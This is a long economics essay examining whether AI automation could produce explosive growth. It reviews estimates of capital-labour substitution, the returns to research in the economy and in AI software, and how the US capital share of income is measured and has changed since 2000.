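Economists estimate σ from how firms' capital per worker varies with wages and the cost of capital. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb-Douglas look reasonable.

However, much of that average seems to come from selective publication. Imprecise studies should overestimate and underestimate the true value about equally often, but if researchers and journals prefer positive, statistically significant results, the published ones will tend to have high estimates. After correcting for this, Gechert and colleagues found an average of 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods lowered it to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval reaching up to 0.6. They concede that the choice of "better" methods is partly subjective,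 but the 0.3 figure requires only a preference for comparing industries instead of countries and for using data on the return to capital as well as on wages.

These results are strong evidence against treating the 75 percent threshold as a literal tipping point, and they change what a rising capital share means. At σ = 0.3, doubling capital per worker with no change in technology would cut capital's share from 40 percent to 12 percent. The accumulation of machines alone therefore can't explain the rise in the share since 2000, contrary to what the economist Thomas Piketty has argued. More likely causes are automation, the movement of work abroad, and the growing dominance of large firms. Of these, only automation brings an economy closer to explosive growth.

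Past estimates of σ are much less informative about future AI, because they describe how firms used looms, lorries and spreadsheets, none of which could do most of what a worker does. Trammell and Korinek agree that σ is at most 1 today, but they ask whether AI will raise it above 1.

One of their models shows how abrupt the change could be. Robots can do any job, but at first they cost too much, so nobody builds them. Goods production is Cobb-Douglas with a capital exponent of 0.4, so robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds two thirds of the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. If each worker has $200,000 of capital, for example, the robot must cost less than $300,000. From then on, each additional robot is a perfect substitute for a worker, and capital's share starts to climb from 40 percent towards 100 percent. Any estimate of σ made before robots were built would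 have been exactly 1, with no sign of the coming switch.

After the switch, though, the capital share would become a useful test. Capital per worker would have to grow 4.5-fold before the share reached 75 percent. At ordinary rates of investment, this would take decades if robots did not get better or cheaper, but there would be much less warning if they improved quickly.

### Substitution inside AI research

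AI companies are the most direct place to look for newer evidence, because they already use machines to improve machines. But their scarce input may be computing power for experiments rather than people. AI could supply unlimited researchers, but they would still need computing power to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They asked whether software progress would explode if AI could fully replace human researchers but computing power stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, where λ again measures the returns to research effort. They consider that possible for software. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ > 1. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers,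 which they find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu get estimates of σ on both sides of 1 from the same data. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it per employee that σ comes out at 2.58. But the laboratories' models also grew, and useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the best current model. If so, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ comes out at about zero. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. The estimate near zero is especially sensitive to that assumption. They do not claim to know which estimate is right, so it is still unknown whether σ in AI research is above or below 1.

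The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the task model to AI research in which some tasks remain for people only, with computing power and the number of human researchers fixed. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work per unit of computing power (efficiency). Progress accelerates without limit only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of virtual researchers never grows.

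The conditions are that doubling all research done so far at least doubles the work that AI can do, and that it at least doubles the ceiling that human-only tasks impose on research. Tadepalli estimates that such a doubling multiplies AI's work by 2.1 and the ceiling by 11. The estimate of 11 is based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Judging by the spread of task lengths in those tests, each doubling of the length AI can complete lets it take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

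Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges, so the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied.

The answer depends little on σ. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of the whole economy, and allows a range from 0 to 0.83. Learning the true value would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45 percent for learning the speed of efficiency gains. Even at σ = 0, where no task can make up for another, the central estimates would still barely satisfy the condition on human tasks. People are always needed in this model, but their tasks shrink fast enough to stop holding research back.

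In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, and that figure has been rising. They also stress that the feedback could strengthen if AI becomes useful for more of the research process, or weaken if people, computing power or data run short. A laboratory could pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it again.

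### What kind of AI would be enough

Davidson considers three answers to the question of what level of AI would cause explosive growth, and he puts least weight on the one that involves the capital share:

- **AI that pushes capital's share past a tipping point.** This is the 75 percent threshold, which he keeps in play only because Cobb-Douglas fits the last century fairly well.
- **AI that raises σ above 1.** He finds this more convincing. Explosive growth would be plausible if it happened in either goods or knowledge production, and likely if it happened in both. The weakness is that a single σ ignores the differences between tasks.
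- **AI that automates tasks very quickly.** He gives this the most weight. Automating one task gives growth a temporary boost, so a fast enough stream of newly automated tasks could keep growth at 30 percent, provided that investment and technology keep up.

The task-based model does not explain what drives automation, and workers in it move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. In reality, retraining and moving take time, which would slow growth unless machines did everything.

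The main support for Cobb-Douglas is a century of fairly stable capital shares, but σ below 1 explains them equally well if technology mostly makes workers more effective. The direct estimates favour that explanation. Davidson calls an elasticity of exactly 1 a knife-edge assumption, because even a slight departure from it changes the long-run outcome. The 75 percent figure is better understood as a rough measure of how important machines must become than as a threshold at which the economy's path changes.

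What AI automates also matters. In Trammell and Korinek's review, automating production has the more predictable effect, which is that growth accelerates and labour's share falls towards zero. If each machine can build more machines per year as technology improves, their number might double in one year and triple in the next. They find that growth still accelerates and labour's share still falls under most other assumptions, including different saving rates. The main exception is land, which can limit growth to a constant, though very high, rate.

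Automating research while people still make the goods could have a much smaller effect or a much larger one. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the effect might be small. Some experiments must be done in sequence, so more researchers may not help. Virtual researchers may also lack information that only real economic activity provides. And if each invention quickly made the last one obsolete, companies would earn too little from inventions to keep paying for them.

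On the other hand, automated researchers could be copies of the best available system, and they could work together as one large mind, which separate human brains cannot do. If their research then produced results fast enough, growth would be explosive even though production still needed workers. This explosive growth requires λ > 1−φ. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, λ is only a third of the level it must exceed, but research gets harder at different rates in different fields. Labour would probably keep a positive share of income, so the national accounts could show an ordinary capital share during the fastest growth in history.

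## Estimates of how fast research gets harder

Davidson's 75 percent threshold depends on his value of −2 for φ, the exponent that describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If capital has the same share in producing goods and knowledge, growth accelerates without limit once that share exceeds

(1−φ) / (1−φ+η)

With η, the exponent on technology, at its usual value of 1, the threshold varies widely:

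| φ | Research needed to keep up the same percentage growth after technology doubles | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 16 times as much | 80% |
| −2 | 8 times | 75% |
| −1 | 4 times | 67% |
| 0 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 33% |

If φ were 0.5, an economy with capital shares of 40 percent would already be past the threshold. But American growth has not accelerated for about 150 years. If capital's share was 40 percent in both activities, then 0.4/0.6 cannot have exceeded 1−φ, so on this model φ is at most one third.

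This limit on φ is loose. If φ were 0.4, a 2.5-fold improvement in technology would raise the growth rate only from 2 percent to about 2.1 percent, too little to notice. And if capital's share in research was only 20 percent, φ could be as high as two thirds. To reach an estimate as low as −2, economists also have to use the fact that research has expanded enormously while growth has stayed about the same.

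### Nearly thirty times the research for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort directly with its results. To measure effort, they divided American investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. To measure results, they used total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain.

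In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed these data for 1948 to 2014. Over that period, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year, or nearly 30-fold in total, while productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year, or 2.5-fold in total. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the growth produced by a given amount of research halves every 13 years.

In this model, productivity growth is proportional to research effort times A^(φ−1), where A is the level of productivity. Each time A doubles, growth per researcher falls by a factor of 2^(1−φ). Comparing the fall in growth per researcher with the rise in A gives 1−φ of about 3.1, so φ is about −2.1.

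They found the same decline in every field they examined, from agriculture to medicine to computing, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* recounts. But a steep fall in research productivity doesn't always mean a low φ. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 16 percent more researchers than the last, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. If all research were like chip research, the threshold share would be about 17 percent.

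### Only a ratio can be measured

The figure of 3.1 assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Trammell and Korinek's point that the data determine only the ratio λ/(1−φ) holds whenever research effort and productivity both grow at steady rates. The American series come very close to this, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues estimate that, as a result, 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating λ from φ as three years would.

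Their own best fit has λ at 1.33 and 1−φ at 5.4, which would make φ −4.4. That looks far more pessimistic than −2.1, but the ratio is about 0.25, not far below the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found. We can call this ratio r, the returns to research. If an economy doubles its research effort for good, its technology ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. With η at 1, the threshold for equal shares is

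1 / (1 + r)

An r of 0.32 gives 76 percent, and an r of 0.25 gives 80 percent. The backward check becomes r ≤ 1.5 for any λ. Different papers' estimates of φ are hard to compare unless they assume the same λ, so r is the better number to follow.

Even r is less certain than these figures suggest. Its standard error is about 0.06, but only after ruling out the possibility that more research slows progress. When Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort has any effect on American productivity, they could not reject the hypothesis that it has none (p = 0.13). They conclude that anyone who believes research drove productivity growth must have other reasons. One such reason is that much of modern technology plainly came out of laboratories, but that doesn't tell us whether r is 0.2 or 0.6.

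Several measurement problems could move it that far:

- **Productivity growth has other causes.** One estimate attributes about half of American productivity growth from 1997 to 2015 to business shifting towards firms with high profit margins. If half of all growth since 1948 had nothing to do with research, r would be 0.16 and the threshold 86 percent.
- **New researchers may be less able than earlier ones.** As research expands, it draws in people less suited to it, so effective research effort grows more slowly than the headcount. Correcting for this would raise r and lower the threshold. Copies of an AI system would not have this problem.
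- **Economists disagree about what counts as research.** Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, divide research and development spending alone by researchers' wages. Their measure grew by 2.45 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, less than half the rate in the broader series. If productivity had still grown by 1.41 percent, r would be 0.58 and the threshold 63 percent. Productivity grew more slowly for much of that period, so the true difference is smaller.

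### Putting capital into the formula

Bloom and colleagues' formula has a single research input, but Davidson's condition needs a separate term for equipment. Their φ can be used in Davidson's condition only if the single input grew about as fast as the combination of people and equipment.

Growiec and colleagues estimate that the stock of American research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1 percent. If capital has a 40 percent weight, the combined input grew by about 2.6 percent a year, slightly faster than their spending measure and a quarter faster than the headcount. Faster input growth for the same progress means that research gets harder faster, so r falls. If r starts at 0.32, the threshold rises by about one percentage point if the original measure was spending, and by about four if it was the headcount.

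This correction is small. A bigger problem is that Growiec and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between research capital and researchers at 0.7 to 0.8. When it is below 1, researchers remain a bottleneck, so the 75 percent figure is no longer meaningful for the research half of the model. They think that equipment has been the scarce input, and that ideas seem harder to find because finding them takes increasingly sophisticated laboratories.

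### Ideas or growth?

They reach that conclusion partly because they count patent applications instead of productivity. Applications per researcher rose by about 1 percent a year. The most detailed work of this kind, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), matches patents to census records of all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

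Patents per dollar of research fell among publicly traded companies, as earlier economists had found, but rose among all firms. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose in both groups, as did citations from other firms. Early in the period, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent later received about 2.6 percent more patents, compared with 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's new patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. But firms with the same growth in patents grew more slowly after 2002 than before, for reasons common to all firms.

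Measuring technology by patents would give a φ much higher than −2 and a much lower threshold. In Growiec and colleagues' data, the stock of patents in force grew by 2.4 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as their measure of research effort. That implies an r of about 1 and a φ of about 0, for which the table gives a threshold of 50 percent.

However, the table uses an η of 1, which is correct only when technology is measured by what it adds to productivity. If 2.4 percent more patents came with 1.41 percent more productivity, η is about 0.6 and the threshold is 63 percent. The productivity figures gave the same threshold with the same measure of research, because counting patents instead of productivity changes both φ and η, and the two changes offset each other.

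The slowdown common to all firms matters more. If regulation or weaker competition held back growth while research remained as useful as ever, productivity data would understate r, and the threshold would be lower than 75 percent. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now gain less from each other's ideas. In that case the full effect of research did weaken, and Bloom and colleagues were right about the economy even if they were wrong about individual laboratories. The new evidence makes confidence in −2 harder to defend, but it doesn't provide a replacement value.

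### Faster returns in software

Estimates for software have been much higher. Erdil and colleagues measured progress in Stockfish, an open-source chess program, by how much less computing power it needs to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Dividing the growth rate of progress (55 percent a year) by that of research effort (23 percent) gives an r of 2.4. But this shortcut works poorly when growth is uneven, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. A statistical model that allows for such jumps gives an r of 0.83.

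For four other kinds of software, only one long-run rate of improvement was available for each, so the estimates combine that rate with the number of people publishing papers in the field. The last column shows what the threshold would be if all research in the economy had the same returns. The ranges cover 90 percent of the probability, and the first two are approximated from standard errors.

| Field | Returns to research (r) | Range | Threshold for equal shares |
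|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | 80% |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 55% |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 48% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 39% |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 22% |

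The returns for SAT solvers cannot hold across the whole economy, because growth would then have been accelerating for decades. But they could hold in one part of it, which could accelerate on its own. Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software and run on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.44, this doubling eventually makes the software 2.7 times as efficient, which allows still more researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.83, the gain is only 1.8-fold, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. The dividing line is r = 1, the condition Whitfill and Wu use for the case where AI can fully replace human researchers.

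In the economy as a whole, doubling research effort raises technology by only about 25 percent, so new ideas cannot sustain accelerating growth without a large contribution from capital. Software research does not need new factories, because its product is a research input that costs almost nothing to copy.

The estimates above 1 are shaky. Counting authors leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which also grew, so r is probably too high. In chess, where the data allowed a proper fit, r was about a third of the simple ratio. The same correction would lower the estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to about 0.5. Tadepalli's 2026 estimate that doubling all AI research done so far multiplies the work AI can do by 2.1 implies an r just above 1. This evidence isn't enough to say with confidence whether r for AI software is above or below 1.

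Acceleration in software need not spread to other sectors, as the history of computer chips suggests. Economists use calibrated models to estimate how much a boom in one sector would lift each of the others.

### Why 0.68 is a different number

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same estimate of r to argue that explosive growth is hard to avoid once AI can replace workers. In their model, an economy can buy more of everything it needs, including AI workers and AI researchers. Output is

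Y = A × K^α

where K now includes AI workers as well as machines. Suppose that the economy doubles K and its research effort. Output rises by a factor of 2^α because of the extra machines and workers, and eventually by another 2^r because of better technology. If α + r is greater than 1, output more than doubles, so returns are increasing and growth accelerates. With r at 0.32, α has to exceed only 0.68.

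The 0.68 figure and Davidson's 75 percent are points on the same boundary. The 75 percent figure applies when people still do a quarter of the work in both factories and laboratories, while 0.68 applies when laboratories need no people. With research fully automated, Davidson's condition requires α to exceed two thirds, which differs slightly from 0.68 because he uses an r of one third. Since people still do most research, we can't compare 0.68 with today's capital share of about 40 percent and conclude that the economy is nearer to explosive growth than Davidson thought.

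Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is more useful as a safety margin. If AI replaced all workers and land kept 5 percent of income, α would be 0.95. Growth would then accelerate for any r above 0.05, which is less than a sixth of Bloom and colleagues' estimate. With λ at 1, φ could be as low as −19. The uncertainty about φ therefore greatly affects the threshold under partial automation but hardly affects whether full automation would be enough. The margin would shrink if land or energy became scarce and took a larger share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu think that problem is distant, since energy supplies would allow 1,000 to 10,000 times as many workers at today's energy use per person.

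They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given AI that can do most or all tasks. Regulation could slow the use of AI, and the prediction relies on applying models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### The case against

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that AI will speed up growth but doubts that growth of 30 percent a year could be sustained. It mainly disputes the assumption that r stays at 0.32. It predicts that the returns will trend towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, because additional workers eventually add little. It gives the example of Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of one more worker very low.

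The general worry is fair, because Bloom and colleagues measured r while research effort grew 30-fold, and nobody knows whether r would stay the same through the next thousand-fold increase. But the essay doesn't estimate how fast r would fall, and with α at 0.95 it would have to fall a long way. Qatar is also a weak comparison, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model machines and technology grow along with the number of workers.

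The 0.32 figure already accounts for a second objection, that increasing returns in one firm or city need not add up to increasing returns for a country. New ideas for making pizza, for example, don't help anyone make hamburgers. But the figure comes from comparing all American research with the productivity of the whole economy, so ideas that help only one industry count only for what they add to the total.

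The essay also argues that people must ultimately buy what AI produces. If owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This could matter eventually, but spending on machines counts towards output, as consumption does, and could support rapid growth for some time. The essay makes a stronger case about bottlenecks, which could persist if customers insist on human service in some jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the jobs already automated could still produce an enormous, if temporary, rise in output.

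The most serious objection, if correct, is that the equations have the wrong form. The economist Thomas Philippon finds that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, with one upward break in the American data since about 1890, around 1930. If AI brought another such break, the percentage growth rate would jump and then decline. Fort and colleagues find that firms get more patents from extra research, which they regard as indirect evidence against such linear growth in ideas. However, linear growth and slow exponential growth look much alike over a few decades.

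Erdil and Besiroglu make a separate argument that doesn't depend on research. They hold technology fixed, so r is effectively zero, and let the economy build AI workers and ordinary capital. If an AI system that replaces one worker costs $15,000, their rough estimate from 2023 hardware prices and the computing power of the human brain, saving about 20 percent of output is enough for growth above 30 percent a year. This growth is explosive but not super-exponential. It depends on the price of an AI worker, cheap enough robots for physical work, and enough land and energy, but not on φ.

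## National accounts: capital's share in producing goods and services

Davidson's value of 40 percent for α, the exponent on capital in goods production, comes from the way national income divides between capital and labour. Statisticians usually publish labour's share, and economists treat most of the rest as capital's. In the official American series, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, labour's share is now at a record low:

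| Date | US labour share, business outside farming |
|---|---|
| 1950 (average) | 63.1% |
| End of 2000 | 62.8% |
| Third quarter of 2006 | 59.0% |
| End of 2011 | 56.0% |
| Third quarter of 2016 | 58.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

Labour's share was about the same at the end of the twentieth century as in 1950, and has since fallen by nearly 10 percentage points. It has fallen by 6 points over the last 20 years, despite a rise of 2.4 points between 2011 and 2016. These changes are approximate because the older figures come from data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017 and has since revised.

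The series covers about three quarters of the economy, because the bureau leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing. A broader measure, employees' pay as a share of all income produced in the country, fell from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970 to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

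Worldwide, labour's share is about as low but has fallen much more slowly. *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024), from the United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, puts it at 52.3 percent in 2024, down 1.6 points in 20 years. Over that time, output per hour rose by 58 percent and labour income per hour by 53 percent. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) uses the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts, and finds an average fall of 2.6 points between 1995 and 2019 across 57 countries, weighted by the size of their economies.

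Labor's share of GDP differs between countries. *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) lists ILO figures of 55.8 percent for the United States, 58 percent for the European Union, 62.9 percent for Germany and 51.3 percent for China. In Turkey, employees' pay fell from 40.2 percent of GDP in 2016 to 26.1 percent in 2022, then rose to 36.6 percent in 2025. These changes were much too fast for automation to be the cause.

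In the same list, labour's share is 29.6 percent in Ireland and 27.5 percent in Qatar. Counting all other income as capital's share would put both countries within five points of Davidson's 75 percent threshold, though neither is close to running its economy on machines. In Qatar, much of that other income comes from natural gas, and in Ireland it is largely profit that multinational companies book there. We have to exclude such income to derive α from the accounts.

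### What to count as capital's share

Karabarbounis reports that American employees' pay was $11.4 trillion in 2019, or 53 percent of the $21.5 trillion GDP. The other 47 percent includes sales, property and other taxes on production, which go to neither workers nor owners. The usual solution is to divide these taxes between labour and capital in proportion to what each already gets, which is the same as leaving them out of the total. That lowers capital's share from 47 to 43 percent.

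This 43 percent still includes, as capital income, everything that the owners of unincorporated businesses earn. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, who earns both a wage for driving and a return on the car, while the tax authorities see only one sum. If we assume that these businesses use labour and capital in the same proportions as other businesses, capital's share falls by another 5 points, to 38 percent. If we instead treat all the owners' income as labour income, the share falls by 8 points, to 35 percent.

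The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees. Karabarbounis thinks this is less natural, since many people accept lower pay to be their own boss, whereas a plumber working alone probably needs much the same tools as a plumbing company. The choice affects the trend as well as the level. The Bureau's own analysis attributes between a third and a half of the fall in its headline labor share, up to 2016, to its treatment of the self-employed. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* reports that the headline average fell by nearly 6 points, from 63 percent in 1947–2000 to 57.2 percent after 2010. The method therefore accounts for 2 to 3 of those points.

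Tax law causes a similar problem. More American companies now pass their profits straight to their owners, who pay the tax themselves. Partners in law firms and hedge funds often receive their pay in this form, and the Commerce Department counts it as profit.

α should exclude all of these labour earnings, so the 2019 figure of 38 percent is a better starting point than 43 percent. If taxes and self-employment income have remained the same fractions of national income since then, the 49.6 percent figure for late 2026 implies a capital share of about 42 percent.

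**Depreciation.** In 2019, $3.5 trillion of output went to replacing capital that wore out or became obsolete. Subtracting it from both capital's income and total income lowers capital's share from 38 to 24 percent. This is the largest adjustment, but the gross share is the right one to compare with the threshold, because the exponent α describes how much machines contribute to total output, and the growth model subtracts depreciation separately, in the equation for capital.

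Sherk (2016), in *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argued that faster depreciation and changes in measuring self-employment explain all of the apparent fall in labour's share. He was interested in workers' well-being, for which labour's share net of depreciation may be the better measure. But if companies now spend more of their income replacing computers and software, α has still risen. Labour's headline share has fallen another 5 points since he wrote.

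**Housing.** Nearly all the income from housing is capital income, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. In the industry data that Karabarbounis uses, real estate produces about 12 percent of American output, and labour receives only 8 percent of what the industry produces. Excluding real estate lowers capital's share by about 7 percentage points. The effect of housing alone is smaller, because the industry also includes offices and shops. There is a good case for leaving houses out. People can build more of them, but they produce shelter, which can't be turned into more machines or laboratories, so they contribute little to the feedback between output and investment.

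When a company pays programmers $1 million to write code that will last for years, statisticians now count the code as $1 million of additional output. The accounts already included the programmers' wages, so the whole $1 million is added to capital income. American companies invested about 5 percent of GDP in software, research and similar products in 2019. Treating that spending as an everyday cost, as statisticians once did, would lower capital's share by 3 or 4 percentage points.

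Karabarbounis defends the present treatment because these investments bring their owners income in later years. For the threshold, α should include software, because companies use it in production and can buy more of it as output grows. Income from patents should be left out, because research produces ideas, which the model already counts as technology.

**Government.** In the national accounts, public roads, schools and offices are treated as earning nothing beyond their depreciation. Giving them an ordinary return would raise capital's share by roughly 3 percentage points, judging by the difference between two versions of the industry data. This adjustment raises α because public buildings and roads can be accumulated.

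**Land and natural resources.** Income from land counts as capital income in the national accounts, but a richer society cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek estimate that all natural resources receive under 5 percent of income, so excluding them would lower capital's share by less than 5 percentage points in a typical economy.

**Profits from market power.** A company that owns its machines pays no rent for them, but it does give something up, since it could have sold them and invested the money. That lost return, together with wear and tear, is the cost of capital. Anything a company earns beyond its wages and the cost of capital is pure profit. It appears in the accounts as capital income, although no machine produced it. For a Cobb-Douglas economy, the formula that Karabarbounis gives for labour's share simplifies to

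labour share = (1−α) / (μ × θ)

Here μ (mu) is the ratio of prices to the cost of producing one more unit, and θ (theta) is the ratio of what one more worker adds to revenue to what that worker is paid. In competitive markets both equal 1. If companies gain power over their customers, μ rises and labour's share falls, even if technology doesn't change. Greater power over employees would likewise raise θ and lower labour's share, but the recent studies that Karabarbounis cites find that this power has been declining.

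Estimates of μ vary widely. Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman calculated in 2014 that markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, had risen by about 6 percentage points worldwide over four decades. Simcha Barkai found a rise of about 17 points in the United States. Jan De Loecker and colleagues, who compared companies' sales with the direct costs of what they sold, found that American markups had risen from about 20 percent to 60 percent. With labour's share at 60 percent, a markup of 60 percent would put α at 0.04, leaving almost nothing for the country's factories, offices and computers. Companies' overheads may absorb part of such a markup. Karabarbounis believes markups have risen, but he thinks an increase that large makes no economic sense.

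### From a 40 percent share to a range for α

Suppose that capital's share is 40 percent after dividing up production taxes and the income of the self-employed. Of every $100 of income, workers receive $60. Owners of land and natural resources receive $5, and the rest goes to pure profit and to machines, buildings and software:

| | No markup | Markup of 6% | Markup of 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $60 | $60 | $60 |
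| Land and natural resources | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Pure profit | $0 | $6 | $15 |
| Machines, buildings and software | $35 | $29 | $20 |
| α | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| α without real estate | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

With a markup of 6 percent, a company sells for $106 what costs it $100, so pure profit is about 6 percent of income. The exponent α is capital's share of costs, so we divide $29 by the remaining $94 instead of by $100. In the last row, we also remove $12.50 of real estate income, of which $1 is wages and $5 is land rent, assuming all land rent comes from real estate.

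The table gives estimates of how much markups rose, so if prices were already above costs before the rise, pure profit is larger and α is lower. However, including a normal return on public buildings and roads would add about 3 points to α, and starting from the 42 percent share of late 2026 would add about 2. A reasonable range for α is therefore about 0.2 to 0.4, with Davidson's figure at the top.

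With or without these corrections, the loop gain today is well below 1, the level it must exceed for growth to accelerate without limit. With Davidson's other numbers, including an exponent of 0.4 on capital in research, it is 0.17 if α is 0.2 and 0.22 if α is 0.4. The corrections matter more for how far α still has to rise. If machines did all research, α would need to exceed two thirds, which is 27 points above Davidson's starting value but 37 points above 0.3.

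### Why capital's share has risen since 2000

A rise in capital's measured share brings the economy closer to the threshold only if α has risen, so the cause of the rise matters as much as its size. Labour's share has fallen in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies (all but Brazil, Britain and Russia) and in 16 of 20 American industries. Karabarbounis argues that the declines in countries as different as India and the United States probably have related causes.

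This makes several familiar explanations less convincing as the main cause of the fall in labour's share. If trade were the main cause, labour's share should have risen in poorer countries as labour-intensive industries moved there, but it has fallen in China, India and Mexico too. The fraction of employees with a right to collective bargaining has dropped by about 7 percentage points in the average rich country since the early 2000s, but labour's share has also fallen in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where that fraction stayed high. Labour's share fell in Australia, France and the United States, where minimum wages fell relative to typical pay, and also in Canada, South Korea and Spain, where they rose.

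Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes are technological, but acknowledges that this may not be the majority view. One such explanation is that machines became cheaper. Between 2001 and 2021, the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics in the United States fell by 52 percent, while food prices rose by 59 percent. But cheaper machines raise capital's share only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1, and the average of past estimates, after the best available corrections, is about 0.3.

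Karabarbounis objects that such estimates miss substitution between companies. For example, two firms might sell similar products, one using only workers and the other using only machines. Neither firm can switch between workers and machines, so an estimate of σ within either firm would be zero. But if machines improve, customers move to the firm that uses them, and capital's share of the two firms' combined income rises. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish that σ is above 1 for the whole economy, because that depends on how readily customers switch.

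In Karabarbounis's framework, automation in the strict sense, where machines take over tasks that only people could do before, raises capital's exponent directly and lowers labour's share at any σ. It is hard to measure how much of this automation has happened. Some economists use the fall in labour's share as their measure of automation, so we can't use their results to work out how much of the fall automation caused.

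The ILO looked for unexpected jumps in output per hour in 36 mostly rich countries between 2003 and 2019 and tracked what followed. A typical jump raised output per hour by 2.1 percent and lowered employees' share of income by 0.3 percentage points in the same year. Hours worked recovered within about a year, but the fall in employees' share was still sizeable after four years, though that estimate is less certain. This fits automation, but the method doesn't separate automation from other new technology. The jumps are also ordinary fluctuations around a trend, so adding up their effects would not explain the trend.

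Estimates of markups are the most useful for dividing the total. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide fall in labour's share to higher markups and the other half to cheaper capital goods. The 17-point rise in markups that Barkai estimated would alone have lowered labour's share from 62 to 53 percent, more than the fall of about 7 points that Karabarbounis measures since 1946. On that estimate, machines and buildings now receive a smaller share of income than before. These studies therefore attribute between none and half of the fall in labour's share to machines, and cheaper machines are not quite the same as automation. Both methods require an estimate of the cost of capital, which is uncertain because some investments are unmeasured and investing is risky.

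The headline US labor share has fallen by nearly 10 percentage points since 2000, and about 2 of those points come from how the self-employed are treated. If markups account for half of the remaining 8, α has risen by about 4 points in a quarter of a century.

The latest part of the fall looks even less like automation. Employees' pay has fallen by 3 to 4 percentage points as a share of national income since 2019, while the pre-tax profits of companies operating in the United States have risen from 9 percent to a record 13.2 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. The rise in profits is large enough to account for the whole fall in pay. Information technology companies now earn about 30 percent of S&P 500 profits, up from less than 20 percent before the pandemic. Some of this is a normal return on new data centres, but much of it is probably pure profit from selling scarce chips and software,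 which competition could reduce.

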